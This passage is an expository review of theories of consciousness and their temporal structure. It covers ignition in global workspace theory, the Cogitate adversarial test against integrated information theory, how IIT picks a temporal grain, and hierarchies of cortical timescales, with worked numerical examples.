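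A small change to the leaky integrator shows how this could work. Give it a time constant of 100 ms, and let it receive an extra input of 1 from its own feedback whenever its activity x is above 0.4:

τ dx/dt = −x + input + F(x), with F(x) = 1 if x > 0.4 and F(x) = 0 otherwise

With an input of 1, x rises as 1 − e^(−t/100) and reaches 0.4, the level at which the feedback switches on, after 51 ms. If a mask cuts the input off at 40 ms, x peaks at 0.33 and falls below 0.02 within 300 ms. If the input lasts 20 ms longer, until 60 ms, the feedback switches on before the input ends, and 300 ms after the input ends x is 0.98 and still rising towards 1.

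The loop has a threshold because its feedback is nonlinear, absent below a certain level and strong above it. A linear loop has no threshold, because doubling its input doubles its response. The slower the loop, the longer an input must last to ignite it. With a time constant of 5 ms, the loop would ignite after 2.6 ms, and almost any flicker would get through. Such flickers are too short to ignite the slow loop, but a strong stimulus still ignites it quickly, after 22 ms for an input of 2.

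The starting level of x also matters. If x is already at 0.1 when the image appears, 41 ms is enough to ignite the loop, so a 45 ms image could ignite it on one trial and fail on the next. *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* reports something comparable in large-scale cortical activity slower than 5 cycles per second. Small differences in the starting state left the course of activity much the same, while large differences could switch it to a course associated with unconscious processing.

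This loop is only an illustration. Its two constants put the threshold near 50 ms, so its agreement with masking results is not evidence for it. The loop would also stay on forever, but a real network needs something to switch the activity off, such as inhibition from a competing content.

The brain has synapses with suitable speeds. Glutamate, its main excitatory transmitter, acts on several types of receptor. The current through AMPA receptors fades within a few milliseconds, while the current through NMDA receptors can last around a hundred. NMDA receptors also pass little current unless the receiving neuron is already partly excited, which suits a loop that should amplify only activity already under way. A modeller can therefore use AMPA receptors to carry the feedforward sweep and NMDA receptors to sustain the feedback. It is less clear whether the brain uses the two receptors this way.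 Mudrik and colleagues list selective activation of NMDA receptors only as a possible feature of recurrent processing. The biophysical model in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (Whyte, Müller and colleagues, 2025) relies instead on bursts of spikes in circuits that link the cortex with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. It reproduces the main neural and behavioural signs of awareness in mice that detect faint touches.

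Feedback can also explain why the workspace holds one content at a time. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) simulated many thalamocortical columns, small circuits of cortex and thalamus, with long-range excitatory connections between them. The network had many possible ignited states but entered only one at a time, sometimes without any stimulus. While that state lasted, it could block the processing of external stimuli. *Assessing Consciousness* (2005), a summary published alongside the study, gives the example of a distracted person who walks into a parking meter.

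### Looking for ignition in the brain

If ignition is real, a stimulus that people miss should still produce an early response, but the response should fade without spreading. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009), Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues found this with electrodes inside the skulls of ten patients. Masked words produced activity in several cortical areas, mostly within 300 ms, but no coherent activity between distant areas. Unmasked words produced additional signals that the team linked to conscious processing. However, masking also changes the physical stimulus, so some of the difference might have nothing to do with consciousness.

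A better method is to keep the stimulus constant and compare trials on which the subject detects it with trials on which the subject doesn't. In a 2018 experiment, van Vugt, Roelfsema and others recorded from two visual areas (V1 and V4) and prefrontal cortex in macaques that had to report a barely visible dot. According to Dehaene's account in Mudrik and colleagues, the visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkey reported the dot. Prefrontal neurons showed ignition only when the monkey reported a dot, including on false alarms, when there was none. Dehaene concludes that the visual areas can't be the basis of conscious perception.

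That conclusion is too strong. Recurrent processing theorists expect the feedforward sweep to activate visual cortex even when a monkey misses the dot. They expect a difference in the recurrent part of the response, so a strong response on both kinds of trial doesn't refute their theory. On false alarms, the monkey may have experienced a dot or may only have decided to report one, and a prefrontal signal that accompanies the report fits both possibilities.

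*Evidence accumulation relates to perceptual consciousness and monitoring* describes another way a threshold could arise. The study recorded single neurons in the parietal cortex of one person who had to detect faint vibrations, then extended the findings to healthy volunteers with EEG. In the proposed model, the brain gradually accumulates evidence and the person detects the stimulus if the total reaches a bound, so an all-or-none report can come from activity that changes gradually.

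Individual trials can help separate these accounts. Ignition should either succeed or fail, so activity near the threshold should fall into two groups, with few trials in between. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* reports evidence of such a split in hearing, whether or not listeners had to report what they heard. Earlier tests had mostly used abrupt visual stimuli, which might themselves have caused an abrupt response.

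### Queues and late cues

Experiments in which people do two tasks at once suggest that an early parallel stage feeds a later serial one. When two signals come in quick succession and each needs its own response, the second response is delayed, an effect called the psychological refractory period.

Suppose that each task takes 100 ms of perception, 200 ms of decision and 100 ms of movement, and that only decisions have to happen one at a time. The second signal comes 50 ms after the first. The brain finishes perceiving it at 150 ms, but the second decision can't start until the first ends at 300 ms. The second response therefore comes at 600 ms, which is 550 ms after its signal instead of the usual 400. If the second signal is dimmer and takes 200 ms to perceive, perception ends at 250 ms, before the decision stage is free, so the response still comes at 600 ms. The extra perceptual work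 adds no delay because it happens during the wait. Adding 100 ms to the second decision, in contrast, would delay the response by 100 ms. Experimenters can use this difference to work out which stages run in parallel.

In the attentional blink, people watching a rapid stream of images for two targets often miss the second if it comes soon after the first. Dehaene interprets both this and the refractory period as signs that the workspace was busy, so that the second item had to wait in a buffer, perhaps for too long. The refractory period is weaker evidence for a theory of consciousness, because someone could experience the second signal on time and be late only in deciding how to respond.

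If unconscious buffers exist, it should be possible to bring a stimulus to consciousness after it has gone. In 2013, Sergent and others reported that people perceived a faint striped patch better when a cue drew their attention to its location just after it had disappeared. But the cue might have helped them remember a patch they had already consciously seen.

Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, addressed this by having people reproduce the orientation of the patch. People who saw nothing have to guess, so their answers scatter over all orientations, while people who saw the patch answer near the right orientation, with a precision that depends on how well they remember it. The late cue worked almost entirely by reducing how often people guessed and made little difference to the precision of the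 other answers. This suggests that it gave people access to patches they would otherwise have missed. It doesn't completely rule out an effect on memory, because a person who saw the patch and then forgot it entirely would also guess.

*Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone* extended the idea to meaning. A written word appeared briefly, followed by a mask and then a spoken word. When the spoken word had a related meaning, people were better at identifying the written word and detecting that there had been one, and rated it as more visible. They were no better at reporting its position or whether it was in capitals. The paper takes this as evidence that a word's meaning can become conscious after the mask has erased its visual details. People may sometimes have inferred that there was a written word because the spoken one seemed oddly familiar,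 although that wouldn't obviously make the written word look more visible.

These experiments fit workspace theory well, since a slow stage can pick up what a fast stage left behind. According to *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, later events can alter the perception of a visual target for 400 ms or more after it ends, which is close to the window for fused verniers. But a supporter of recurrent processing theory could still say that the person briefly experienced the patch and that the cue only made the experience reportable.

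### Does late activity reflect reporting?

The same objection applies to the late signals that accompany ignition. Pressing a button to say "seen" requires making a decision, using working memory and preparing a movement, all of which involve frontal and parietal cortex. The P3, a positive EEG wave that begins around 300 ms after a stimulus, was long the best-known marker of ignition, but several experiments have suggested that it depends more on the task than on the experience.

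*Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks independent of task report and eye movement activity* separated signals that depend on report from signals that don't. The report-independent signals were early and brief, while those that depend on report, including the P3, were late and persistent. This counts against a theory that identifies consciousness with the P3. Dehaene now accepts that ignition can occur earlier, at about 200 ms. But the early signals included changes in widespread cortical and subcortical networks, not just visual cortex, so the results don't straightforwardly favour local recurrence.

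Late activity in visual cortex may also be related to report. *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* analysed recordings from mice in two detection tasks. Primary visual cortex responded first to features of the stimulus, and its later response depended on whether the mouse reported the stimulus. In a network model based on these data, the late response needed prefrontal cortex, but prefrontal cortex acted only through parietal cortex, which ultimately controlled the response. A researcher who finds late recurrent activity in visual cortex therefore can't assume that it arose there.

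Recurrent processing theory has a related problem, because showing that local recurrence is enough for experience would require finding an experience that the person can't report. Lamme cites experiments in which recurrent activity in monkeys tracked how visible a stimulus was, even when a shift in the monkeys' response criterion changed their reports. This is good evidence that the activity isn't just a report signal, but it doesn't show that the activity is conscious, because unconscious processing could also be stronger for more visible stimuli.

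### The Cogitate experiment

The largest test of workspace theory so far avoided most reports. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), the Cogitate Consortium compared workspace theory with integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as an irreducible whole. Proponents of both theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the experiment, the predictions and the criteria for failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the protocol in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

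All 256 participants did the same task: 120 in an fMRI scanner, 102 with MEG, and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. For fMRI and MEG, the consortium refined its analyses on a third of the usable data and kept the rest for the final test. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and false fonts (letter-like shapes) one at a time for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. There were 20 examples of each category, shown from the front, left or right. In each block, participants looked for two particular targets, such as one face and one object, which made the letters and false fonts irrelevant to the task. The images were always easy to see, so the experiment compared different visible contents and never compared seen with unseen images.

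The theories made different predictions:

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can decoders read the content? | Best from posterior cortex, with no gain from adding prefrontal cortex | Also from prefrontal cortex |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image, in posterior cortex | Briefly, 0.3 to 0.5 s after the image appears and again after it disappears, in prefrontal cortex |
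| Which areas synchronise? | High-level and early visual areas, throughout the experience | High-level visual areas and prefrontal cortex, briefly |

The question of duration matters most for timescales. Workspace theorists expected an ignition when the image appeared and another when the blank screen replaced it. In between, prefrontal activity would return to baseline, and the brain would keep the content in a silent form. On this view, the experience could be continuous even though the neural events that updated it were brief. IIT's proponents expected neural activity to last as long as the experience.

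The second ignition did not appear. Of 655 electrodes in prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern of a response at both the start and the end of the image. The method could detect this pattern, because ten electrodes in visual areas showed it. A less restricted analysis found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both times, but it responded after 0.15 s, earlier than predicted.

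The results narrowly supported IIT's prediction about duration. Only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes stayed active for as long as the image was shown, and only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes did. Information about whether the image was a face or an object lasted throughout a 1.5 s presentation, but information about a face's orientation faded after 0.5 s. The results counted more directly against IIT's prediction about connectivity, because the consortium found no sustained synchrony between high-level and early visual areas. It found only brief synchrony at low frequencies, mostly explained by the ordinary response to the image appearing.

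The decoding results were mixed for workspace theory. With the implanted electrodes, decoders trained on irrelevant images could tell faces from objects in the relevant ones with over 95% accuracy from posterior cortex and about 70% from prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal information was readable for only about 0.2 to 0.4 s, which fits a brief ignition. But with these electrodes, decoders couldn't identify a face's orientation from prefrontal cortex, though they could from posterior cortex with about 95% accuracy. Adding prefrontal electrodes to posterior ones didn't improve decoding. This fits both theories, because a workspace that only broadcasts information wouldn't add any.

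Workspace theory's prediction about connectivity also failed on the preregistered measure, which compared the phases of brain waves. An exploratory measure based on their amplitude showed brief, content-specific connections with prefrontal cortex at about the time the theory predicts. This is a reasonable lead for further work, but the consortium added the measure after the planned one had shown nothing.

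### The theorists' replies

Dehaene, replying alongside Ferrante and colleagues, stresses that prefrontal cortex did ignite for about 200 ms, even for irrelevant images and regardless of how long the images lasted. He suggests that the second ignition was missing because participants noticed each image, then thought about something else and never attended to its disappearance, which was neither informative nor relevant. They may also have been unaware of the image's orientation. Prefrontal neurons that code for different contents are also intermingled, so electrodes that each record tens of thousands of cells may miss fine details.

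The point about intermingled neurons is a good answer on orientation, but it does less to explain why there was no general response when the image disappeared. The claim about attention is plausible, since the participants saw hundreds of images in a dull task, but it changes the original account, in which a person could go on seeing the image between ignitions. That account was already awkward, because Dehaene says elsewhere that information stored only in the strengths of synapses can't be conscious, which makes it unclear how a silent trace could support an experience lasting more than a second. If participants stopped being conscious of the image, this problem goes away, but the account no longer explains how a continuous experience lasts. Dehaene suggests checking this by making the disappearance interesting, for example by having the object pass behind a screen, and asking people how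 long they remained aware of the object.

A separate preprint, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, argues that the experiment confirmed several workspace predictions but couldn't test the central ones because it had no unseen stimuli. This objection is fair for the claim that ignition distinguishes conscious from unconscious processing. The preprint is less convincing when it gives the predicted window for ignition as 200 to 800 ms, since the agreed window was 300 to 500 ms and a wider window makes the prediction easier to confirm.

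Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, replying for IIT, take the results to support their claim that posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness. They attribute the missing synchrony to poor coverage, since this analysis used only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. They also suggest that the synchrony may occur at lower frequencies than they predicted. Poor coverage is a serious limitation, but appealing to lower frequencies doesn't help much, because the synchrony there was brief too. Recordings alone also can't show that posterior cortex is sufficient, because prefrontal cortex was active as well. Dehaene adds that visual neurons respond selectively even under anaesthesia, so any physiologist would expect sustained visual activity, whatever their theory.

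To test whether any of these signals is necessary, researchers have to interfere with the brain areas that produce them. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compare the two theories in monkeys and mice, where such interventions are easier than in people. But the animals can't describe their experience, so the experimenters will have to decide which behaviour counts as evidence of it.

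## Why integrated information theory selects one temporal grain

According to integrated information theory (IIT), an experience exists at only one temporal grain, even though processes at many timescales can shape the conscious system. IIT, which the Cogitate experiment tested alongside workspace theory, requires neither a slow process nor a difference in speed. Workspace theory, by contrast, needs a store that holds its content longer than the processors do, and recurrent processing theory needs a feedback loop.

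A temporal grain is the length of the time step used to describe a system's states and causal relations. It is independent of how long the system retains information, so a system with a grain of 30 ms can hold a memory for an hour.

### What integrated information measures

IIT starts from properties that it takes to be true of every conceivable experience. *Upper bounds for integrated information* states that every experience exists for its subject, is specific, is a unified whole, is definite and has structure. The theory then turns these properties into conditions on physical systems such as the brain, which it states in terms of causes and effects.

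Integrated information measures how unified a system is. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) describes it as the information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate independently. To calculate it, a theorist needs the probability of every possible next state given every possible present state. The theorist divides the system into parts, replaces the signals between them with noise, and works out how much less can be inferred from the present state about the system's own past and future. The division that loses the least information sets the value, because a system is only as unified as its weakest connection. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) calculates one value for causes and one for effects and keeps the smaller, written φₛ (phi). If one part affects another but is not affected in return, the theorist can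 separate them without loss, and φₛ is zero.

The exclusion postulate is based on the property that experience is definite. A conscious system, which IIT calls a complex, must have one set of units and one grain. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the candidates can in principle range from brain regions down to quarks, and from minutes down to microseconds. Under IIT's "principle of maximal existence", only the candidate with the highest φₛ among those that overlap exists as a conscious system.

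In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) expects integrated information to peak at an intermediate timescale, somewhere between tens and hundreds of milliseconds. He imagines stimulating one half of the brain in many different ways and looking for effects on the other half. After a tenth of a millisecond, no signal has had time to arrive, so integrated information is zero. After 100 ms, different stimuli have had different effects. Waiting much longer adds nothing, given how long signals take to travel and act.

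### How a coarser grain can win

The finest description of a system contains all the detail, so it may seem odd that a coarser one could score higher. But some of the detail is noise, and grouping can remove it. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, made this argument with a simpler measure of causation, and Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016), in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, extended it to integrated information. The current procedure comes from Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*:

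1. Start with the finest units and the shortest updates. Each unit is either 0 or 1.
2. Choose a group of units, a number of updates, and a rule that turns each possible sequence of their states into a single 0 or 1. The group now counts as one larger unit with a longer time step.
3. Work out how the larger units affect one another. To set a unit to 1, put its parts through every sequence that the rule counts as 1, with equal weight, and record what follows.
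4. Calculate φₛ, repeat for all other permitted groups, steps and rules, and keep the maximum.

A group can count as a unit only if it is integrated, and more integrated than any smaller system within it. Otherwise a theorist could make a unit out of unrelated parts. The units of the selected system are its intrinsic units.

The smallest example has two units, A and B, both currently at 0. When both are at 1, each has a 95% chance of being at 1 at the next update. A unit at 0 has a 6% chance if its neighbour is at 1, and in all other cases the chance is 5%. With A at 0, B's state therefore changes A's chance of switching on by one percentage point. Cutting the connections between them makes almost no difference, and φₛ is 0.005.

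We can now treat the pair as one unit that is 1 when A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The unit stays at 1 with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, but switches from 0 to 1 with a probability of only 0.003. Its next state therefore depends strongly on its present state, and φₛ rises to 0.788.

A unit has a 0.997 probability of being at 0 if it was at 0 one step earlier. If noise replaced its earlier state, the probability would be 0.547. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 0.865. Multiplying this by 0.911, the probability that the earlier state was 0, gives 0.788 for causes. The corresponding value for effects is 0.863, and the theory uses the smaller of the two.

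Marshall and colleagues give two larger examples:

| System | Highest φₛ without grouping | φₛ with grouping | What they grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | 0.005 | 0.788 | Both units into one |
| Four units | 0.044 | 1.004 | Two pairs |
| Eight units | 0.135 | 1.118 | Two sets of four, over two updates |

Only the last example involves time. Its two halves copy each other. A signal from one half's output unit reaches intermediate units in the other half at the first update and that half's output unit at the second, so a step of two updates matches the time the copying takes. Marshall and colleagues did not test every possible grouping, so the example shows that some coarser description beats the finest one, not that two updates is the best step. They also grouped units as well as updates, so it is hard to tell how much the longer step contributed.

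Longer steps don't generally help. A noisy unit that keeps its state with a probability of 0.9 at each update matches its original state with a probability of only 0.82 after two updates. Marshall and colleagues note that a single unit can therefore never gain from a longer step. A longer step helps only if it captures an interaction that the shorter one misses.

### One grain among many timescales

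Marshall and colleagues suggest that the temporal grain might be about 30 ms if the brain's intrinsic units are minicolumns (narrow columns of cortical neurons). Faster processes, such as the opening of ion channels, and slower ones, such as low-frequency synchrony and lasting changes in synapses, would still help determine what the brain does. But the person's experience would change only when an intrinsic unit switched between its two states. A change in firing that left all of those states the same could have clear effects elsewhere in the brain without changing the experience.

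In this version of the theory, the state of a larger unit depends on the last few fine-grained updates and can change at each of them, so a grain of 30 ms would be a sliding window and would not divide experience into 30 ms frames. Exclusion requires one definite arrangement of units, but units within a complex could in principle have different grains. However, Marshall and colleagues write that "only one time scale matters intrinsically", and they give no example in which the grains differ.

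A slow module added to a fast network does not join the complex just because it runs at a different speed. If it only receives signals, it lies outside the complex. If it only sends them, it is a background condition, which can change what the fast part does without being part of the conscious system. With connections in both directions, it might join the complex, but only if the combined system has a higher φₛ than the fast part alone.

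The leaky integrator suggests why that could be difficult, although it has continuous states rather than the two that IIT assigns to each unit. With steps of 10 ms, a unit with a time constant of 500 ms takes in only 2% of its input at each step. The fast module then hardly affects the slow one, so cutting the connection between them would make little difference. Over longer steps the effect builds up, but fast units with time constants of 50 ms retain little of their earlier state. A grain that suits the connection between the modules may therefore be a poor one for the connections within the fast module. The slow module could improve the network's performance and still reduce φₛ or leave it unchanged. The calculation would also have to describe the physical machine rather than the program it runs.

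### Can the theory accommodate a longer present?

Northoff and Zilio (2022), in *From Shorter to Longer Timescales*, think that a single short grain can explain one momentary content but not the stream of consciousness. They take IIT to predict a grain of 100 to 300 ms, and distinguish three kinds of integration:

- Inputs combine into one content, such as a musical note, over about 100 to 300 ms.
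- Contents combine with each other over about 300 ms to 3 seconds.
- Contents become part of the continuing stream over more than 3 seconds.

In their view, IIT covers only the combination of inputs. They propose using the temporo-spatial theory of consciousness, which emphasises the brain's slow ongoing activity, to explain the rest. Activity from before a stimulus carries over and interacts with the response to it, so someone thinking of a stadium hears a bang as a starting pistol, while someone thinking of a forest hears it as a hunter's shot.

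The proposal is compatible with exclusion if the slow activity only influences which experience occurs. Northoff and Zilio often describe it that way, calling it "pre-phenomenal", meaning it shapes the possible contents of consciousness without being experienced. They also compare it to IIT's background conditions. On this version, IIT keeps its single grain and gains a more detailed account of what affects the complex from outside.

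Elsewhere they go further and describe multiple overlapping timescales as fundamental to how contents combine, and they say that consciousness is the interaction between the earlier activity and the present content. If the slow process is part of what the experience consists of and has its own grain, the proposal contradicts exclusion, and the two theories can't be joined without changing one of them.

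IIT may not need the stronger version. Northoff and Zilio use the sentences "The mouse in my office is broken" and "The mouse in my office is dead", where the last word determines whether the listener imagines a device or an animal. This shows that understanding a sentence depends on several seconds of input, but not that the experience has a grain of several seconds, because the brain's state when the last word arrives can contain information kept from the earlier words. The same answer applies to Kent and Wittmann, who count IIT among the theories that neglect the seconds range. They are right that a short grain doesn't explain how we hear a phrase as a phrase, but a short-grained state could represent a longer stretch of time, as in the retentional account of the specious present.

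### Objections to exclusion

Because of exclusion, a very small difference in φₛ can determine the grain of experience. If a brain's φₛ were 10.0 at a grain of 30 ms and 9.9 at 300 ms, only the 30 ms system would be conscious. A slight change that reversed the order would move the whole experience to the 300 ms grain, although the brain would work almost exactly as before.

Defenders reply that without exclusion the same neurons would belong to a vast number of overlapping conscious systems, and the theory would count their causal power many times. Exclusion also explains why a person's brain is conscious while the nation they belong to isn't. These are reasonable motives for the postulate, but the argument from experience is weaker. Even if each experience has a definite grain, one brain might have several experiences with different grains. Only the principle of maximal existence rules this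 out. Someone's sense of having a single experience can't confirm that principle, because each of the overlapping subjects would presumably have the same sense.

Another objection is to the claim that coarser descriptions can score higher than finer ones. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the probabilities of the coarse states should follow from those of the fine ones. In the two-unit example, three of the four fine states count as 0 and one counts as 1, so if the fine states were equally likely, the grouped unit would be at 1 a quarter of the time. The method instead treats 0 and 1 as equally likely. Aaronson was criticising Hoel's work on causal emergence, but φₛ relies on the same choice. Marshall and colleagues defend it by arguing that the calculation should describe the system's causal power at the grain of its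 own units, whatever this implies for the fine states.

In the two-unit example, the choice affects the size of the advantage but not which grain is selected. If the grouped unit is at 1 only a quarter of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.36 instead of 0.788, which is still far above 0.005. The objection could change the result in a system where the grains' values are closer together.

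### Searching for the grain in a brain

Nobody can carry out the full procedure on a brain. There are 14 rules for turning the states of two units over one update into a 0 or a 1, but about 10⁷⁷ for four units over two updates, as in each half of the eight-unit example. Researchers would also need the transition probabilities for every state of the brain at its finest grain. Marshall and colleagues accept that their principles can serve at most as "heuristic guidance" towards likely complexes and units, with many assumptions and approximations.

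Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, ran a much smaller search, using an earlier version of the measure, written Φ. They first simulated two units that influenced each other after a delay of 10 time steps, and Φ correctly peaked at 10. They then analysed electrical recordings from the brains of 13 fruit flies, awake and anaesthetised, two channels at a time. They used two methods, one comparing the state at each moment with the state a set interval later, and the other averaging the signal over longer and longer bins.

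In the fly recordings, Φ had no intermediate peak. It was highest at the shortest interval with the first method and at the longest with the second. The ratio of waking to anaesthetised Φ did peak, at about 5 ms, but only with the first method. This is at best weak support for exclusion, which concerns the maximum of Φ itself, not of this ratio. The recordings don't refute exclusion either, because a pair of channels is very unlikely to be the fly's complex.

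Other recordings have given different values. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* reports that Φ calculated from spikes in the primary visual cortex of rodents was highest with a time window of 40 to 50 ms. At that window, Φ was lower in non-REM sleep than in waking. *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography* applied a related measure to groups of four electrodes in six people. In one person, the largest increase after an image appeared was at a lag of 3 ms, but the analysis covered only lags from 1.5 to 12 ms, so it could not have found a peak at 30 ms.

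These studies differ in species, recording method and version of the measure, so the spread from 3 to 50 ms doesn't show that the theory is wrong, but it makes it hard to say what result would count against it. Predictions for people range from about 30 to 300 ms and the peaks depend on the analysis, so almost any value below a second could be accepted as the grain of experience. A stricter test would fix the units, the measure and the expected grain in advance, then check whether the peak stayed at the same timescale as researchers added channels.

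## Timescales across the brain

According to integrated information theory, each conscious system has one grain, but no single timescale describes all of the brain's activity. In the cortex, activity tends to change fastest in the areas that receive signals from the senses and slowest in association areas, which combine information from different sources and contribute to language, memory and planning. The evidence comes from testing how much of the recent past an area needs to respond normally and from measuring how quickly its spontaneous activity fades. Both methods put the areas in roughly the same order, but the first gives durations of seconds and the second gives tenths of a second.

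### Scrambled films and stories

An area's temporal receptive window is the stretch of past input that can still affect its present response. Hasson, Yang and colleagues (2008) introduced the term in *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex*, by analogy with a visual neuron's receptive field, the part of a scene that affects the neuron. They scanned people with fMRI while showing them silent films forwards, backwards, or cut into pieces and shuffled. Responses in early visual areas were highly reproducible in every version, but those in several higher areas were reproducible only when long enough stretches of the film kept their natural order. The necessary stretch was about 12 seconds for the superior temporal sulcus and the precuneus (on the inner surface of the parietal lobe), and about 36 seconds for the frontal eye field and the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal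 and parietal lobes meet.

In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011) did the same with a seven-minute spoken story. They cut the recording at the ends of words, sentences or paragraphs, shuffled the pieces and played each version to 11 people. At every point in the brain, they correlated each listener's activity with the average of the others'. A high correlation means the recording drove activity at that point in the same way in everyone.

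| Version of the story | Average length of the intact pieces | Areas that became reliable at this length |
|---|---|---|
| Played backwards | None | Early auditory cortex |
| Shuffled words | 0.7 s | Neighbouring areas of the superior temporal gyrus |
| Shuffled sentences | 7.7 s | Areas further back along the same gyrus |
| Shuffled paragraphs | 38 s | Temporoparietal junction, precuneus |
| Intact | 7 minutes | Medial prefrontal cortex |

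When the story stopped making sense, activity in the areas with long windows fluctuated about as much as before, but the fluctuations no longer matched from one listener to the next.

The loss of reliability suggests that these areas need input that is coherent over a long stretch, and that without it their activity follows some internal course. Treating them as leaky integrators with very long time constants doesn't explain the loss. Everyone heard the words in the same shuffled order, so a slow integrator would have produced the same response in every listener and looked perfectly reliable. *The Arrow of Time* (Carvalho and Kriegeskorte, 2008), a commentary on the film study, similarly suggests that higher areas may engage with the outside world at some times and disengage from it at others, while remaining active.

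Lerner and colleagues also tested memory more directly. They cut up the brain's response to the shuffled sentences, put the pieces back in the story's original order and compared the result with the response to the intact story. In the sentence-level area of the superior temporal gyrus, the two responses matched, so what came before each sentence made little difference. In the temporoparietal junction, they matched only when the shuffling kept whole paragraphs intact, and in the medial prefrontal cortex they never matched. A mismatch is expected in a region that integrates information slowly, because earlier sentences would still be affecting its response. The team had to exclude sentences shorter than 6 seconds, nearly half of the total, because the blood response blurs neighbouring sentences together.

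These windows are rough estimates. An area that responds reliably to shuffled sentences but not to shuffled words needs more than a word of context and no more than a sentence, which leaves a range of several seconds. The classification also depends on a cut-off. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* describes an experiment with the film *Dog Day Afternoon* in which a point in the brain counted as having a short window if the correlation between viewers exceeded 0.2 in all three versions.

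An area's window may not be fixed, either. The precuneus needed about 12 seconds of a silent film but a whole paragraph of the story. Lerner and colleagues expect windows to depend more on the amount of information than on the time it takes, since people can still understand a sentence at a third of its normal speed.

### The gradient in spontaneous activity

The order of areas is similar at rest, without a story to follow. In 2014, Murray and others compared the resting activity of single neurons in several areas of the monkey cortex. *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention* summarises the evidence that intrinsic timescales are shortest in sensory areas, longer in association areas and longest in prefrontal cortex. In V4, a visual area between the ends of this range, the slower of two timescales averaged 86 ms when monkeys looked at a blank screen.

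People show the same trend. In *Human attention-guided visual perception is governed by rhythmic oscillations and aperiodic timescales*, Raposo, Fiebelkorn and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes on the surface of patients' brains and found that timescales increased from sensory to association cortex, in agreement with the earlier surface recordings by Gao and colleagues.

Over short distances, the gradient is weaker. *Predicting neuronal dynamics with a delayed gain control model* reports that the window over which human visual cortex sums its input lengthens by only about 30% from the primary visual area, V1, to the areas just beyond V3. By comparison, spatial receptive fields more than double in size between V1 and V3. Results from rodents are mixed. *Temporal stability of stimulus representation increases along rodent visual cortical hierarchies* found that intrinsic timescales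 rise along one visual pathway in rats, but the V4 paper cites work on mice in which only the timescales of responses to stimuli rose.

Average timescales are also a poor guide to individual neurons, even when the averages for two areas clearly differ. According to Zeraati and colleagues, even areas at the top of the hierarchy contain many fast neurons. Shi and colleagues compared neurons from 223 regions of the mouse brain and found that a neuron's region explained only 2.5% of the variation in timescale between neurons. Across 36 areas of mouse cortex, the correlation between an area's median timescale and its place in the hierarchy was just 0.41.

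### Why windows outlast intrinsic timescales

If activity fades with a time constant of 200 ms, less than 1% of it remains after a second. An area with that intrinsic timescale would need more than passively decaying activity to connect the beginning of an eight-second sentence with its end.

A network can hold information far longer than its fluctuations last. In the feedback loop used earlier to illustrate ignition, a small disturbance of the active state dies away with a time constant of 100 ms, yet the loop stays active long after its input has ended. Similarly, a light switch springs back at once from a slight nudge but can stay on all day. Intrinsic timescales measure roughly how quickly small disturbances fade, while the story experiments depend on which state the network is holding.

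Context can also come from elsewhere, such as long-term memory. A listener may recall who a character is, and an area that receives this information will respond differently because of a sentence heard minutes ago. Carvalho and Kriegeskorte give the extreme example of someone imagining a face they haven't seen for years. The memory affects activity in visual areas, but few people would say that those areas have a temporal receptive window of several years.

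The methods also account for some of the gap. Experiments using fMRI and pieces of speech at least a word long could not have detected a window of 100 ms. But the blood response doesn't explain the long windows, because it would blur the intact and shuffled versions alike over several seconds. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* also notes that researchers have found the same hierarchy with other recording techniques.

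The same area can therefore have a window of 38 seconds and an intrinsic timescale of 0.2 seconds. The two hierarchies may still be related, since longer-lasting activity could help an area combine successive words. But the main evidence for this is that both hierarchies rank areas in a similar order, and many other properties of the cortex also change between sensory and association areas.

### What makes some areas slower

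The most popular explanation is stronger feedback within an area, which lengthens time constants. If a unit with a time constant of 20 ms sends 50% of its activity back to itself, the activity decays with a time constant of 40 ms. Feedback of 90% gives 200 ms, and 95% gives 400 ms. A modest increase in feedback can therefore lengthen the timescale a lot, especially when the feedback is already strong.

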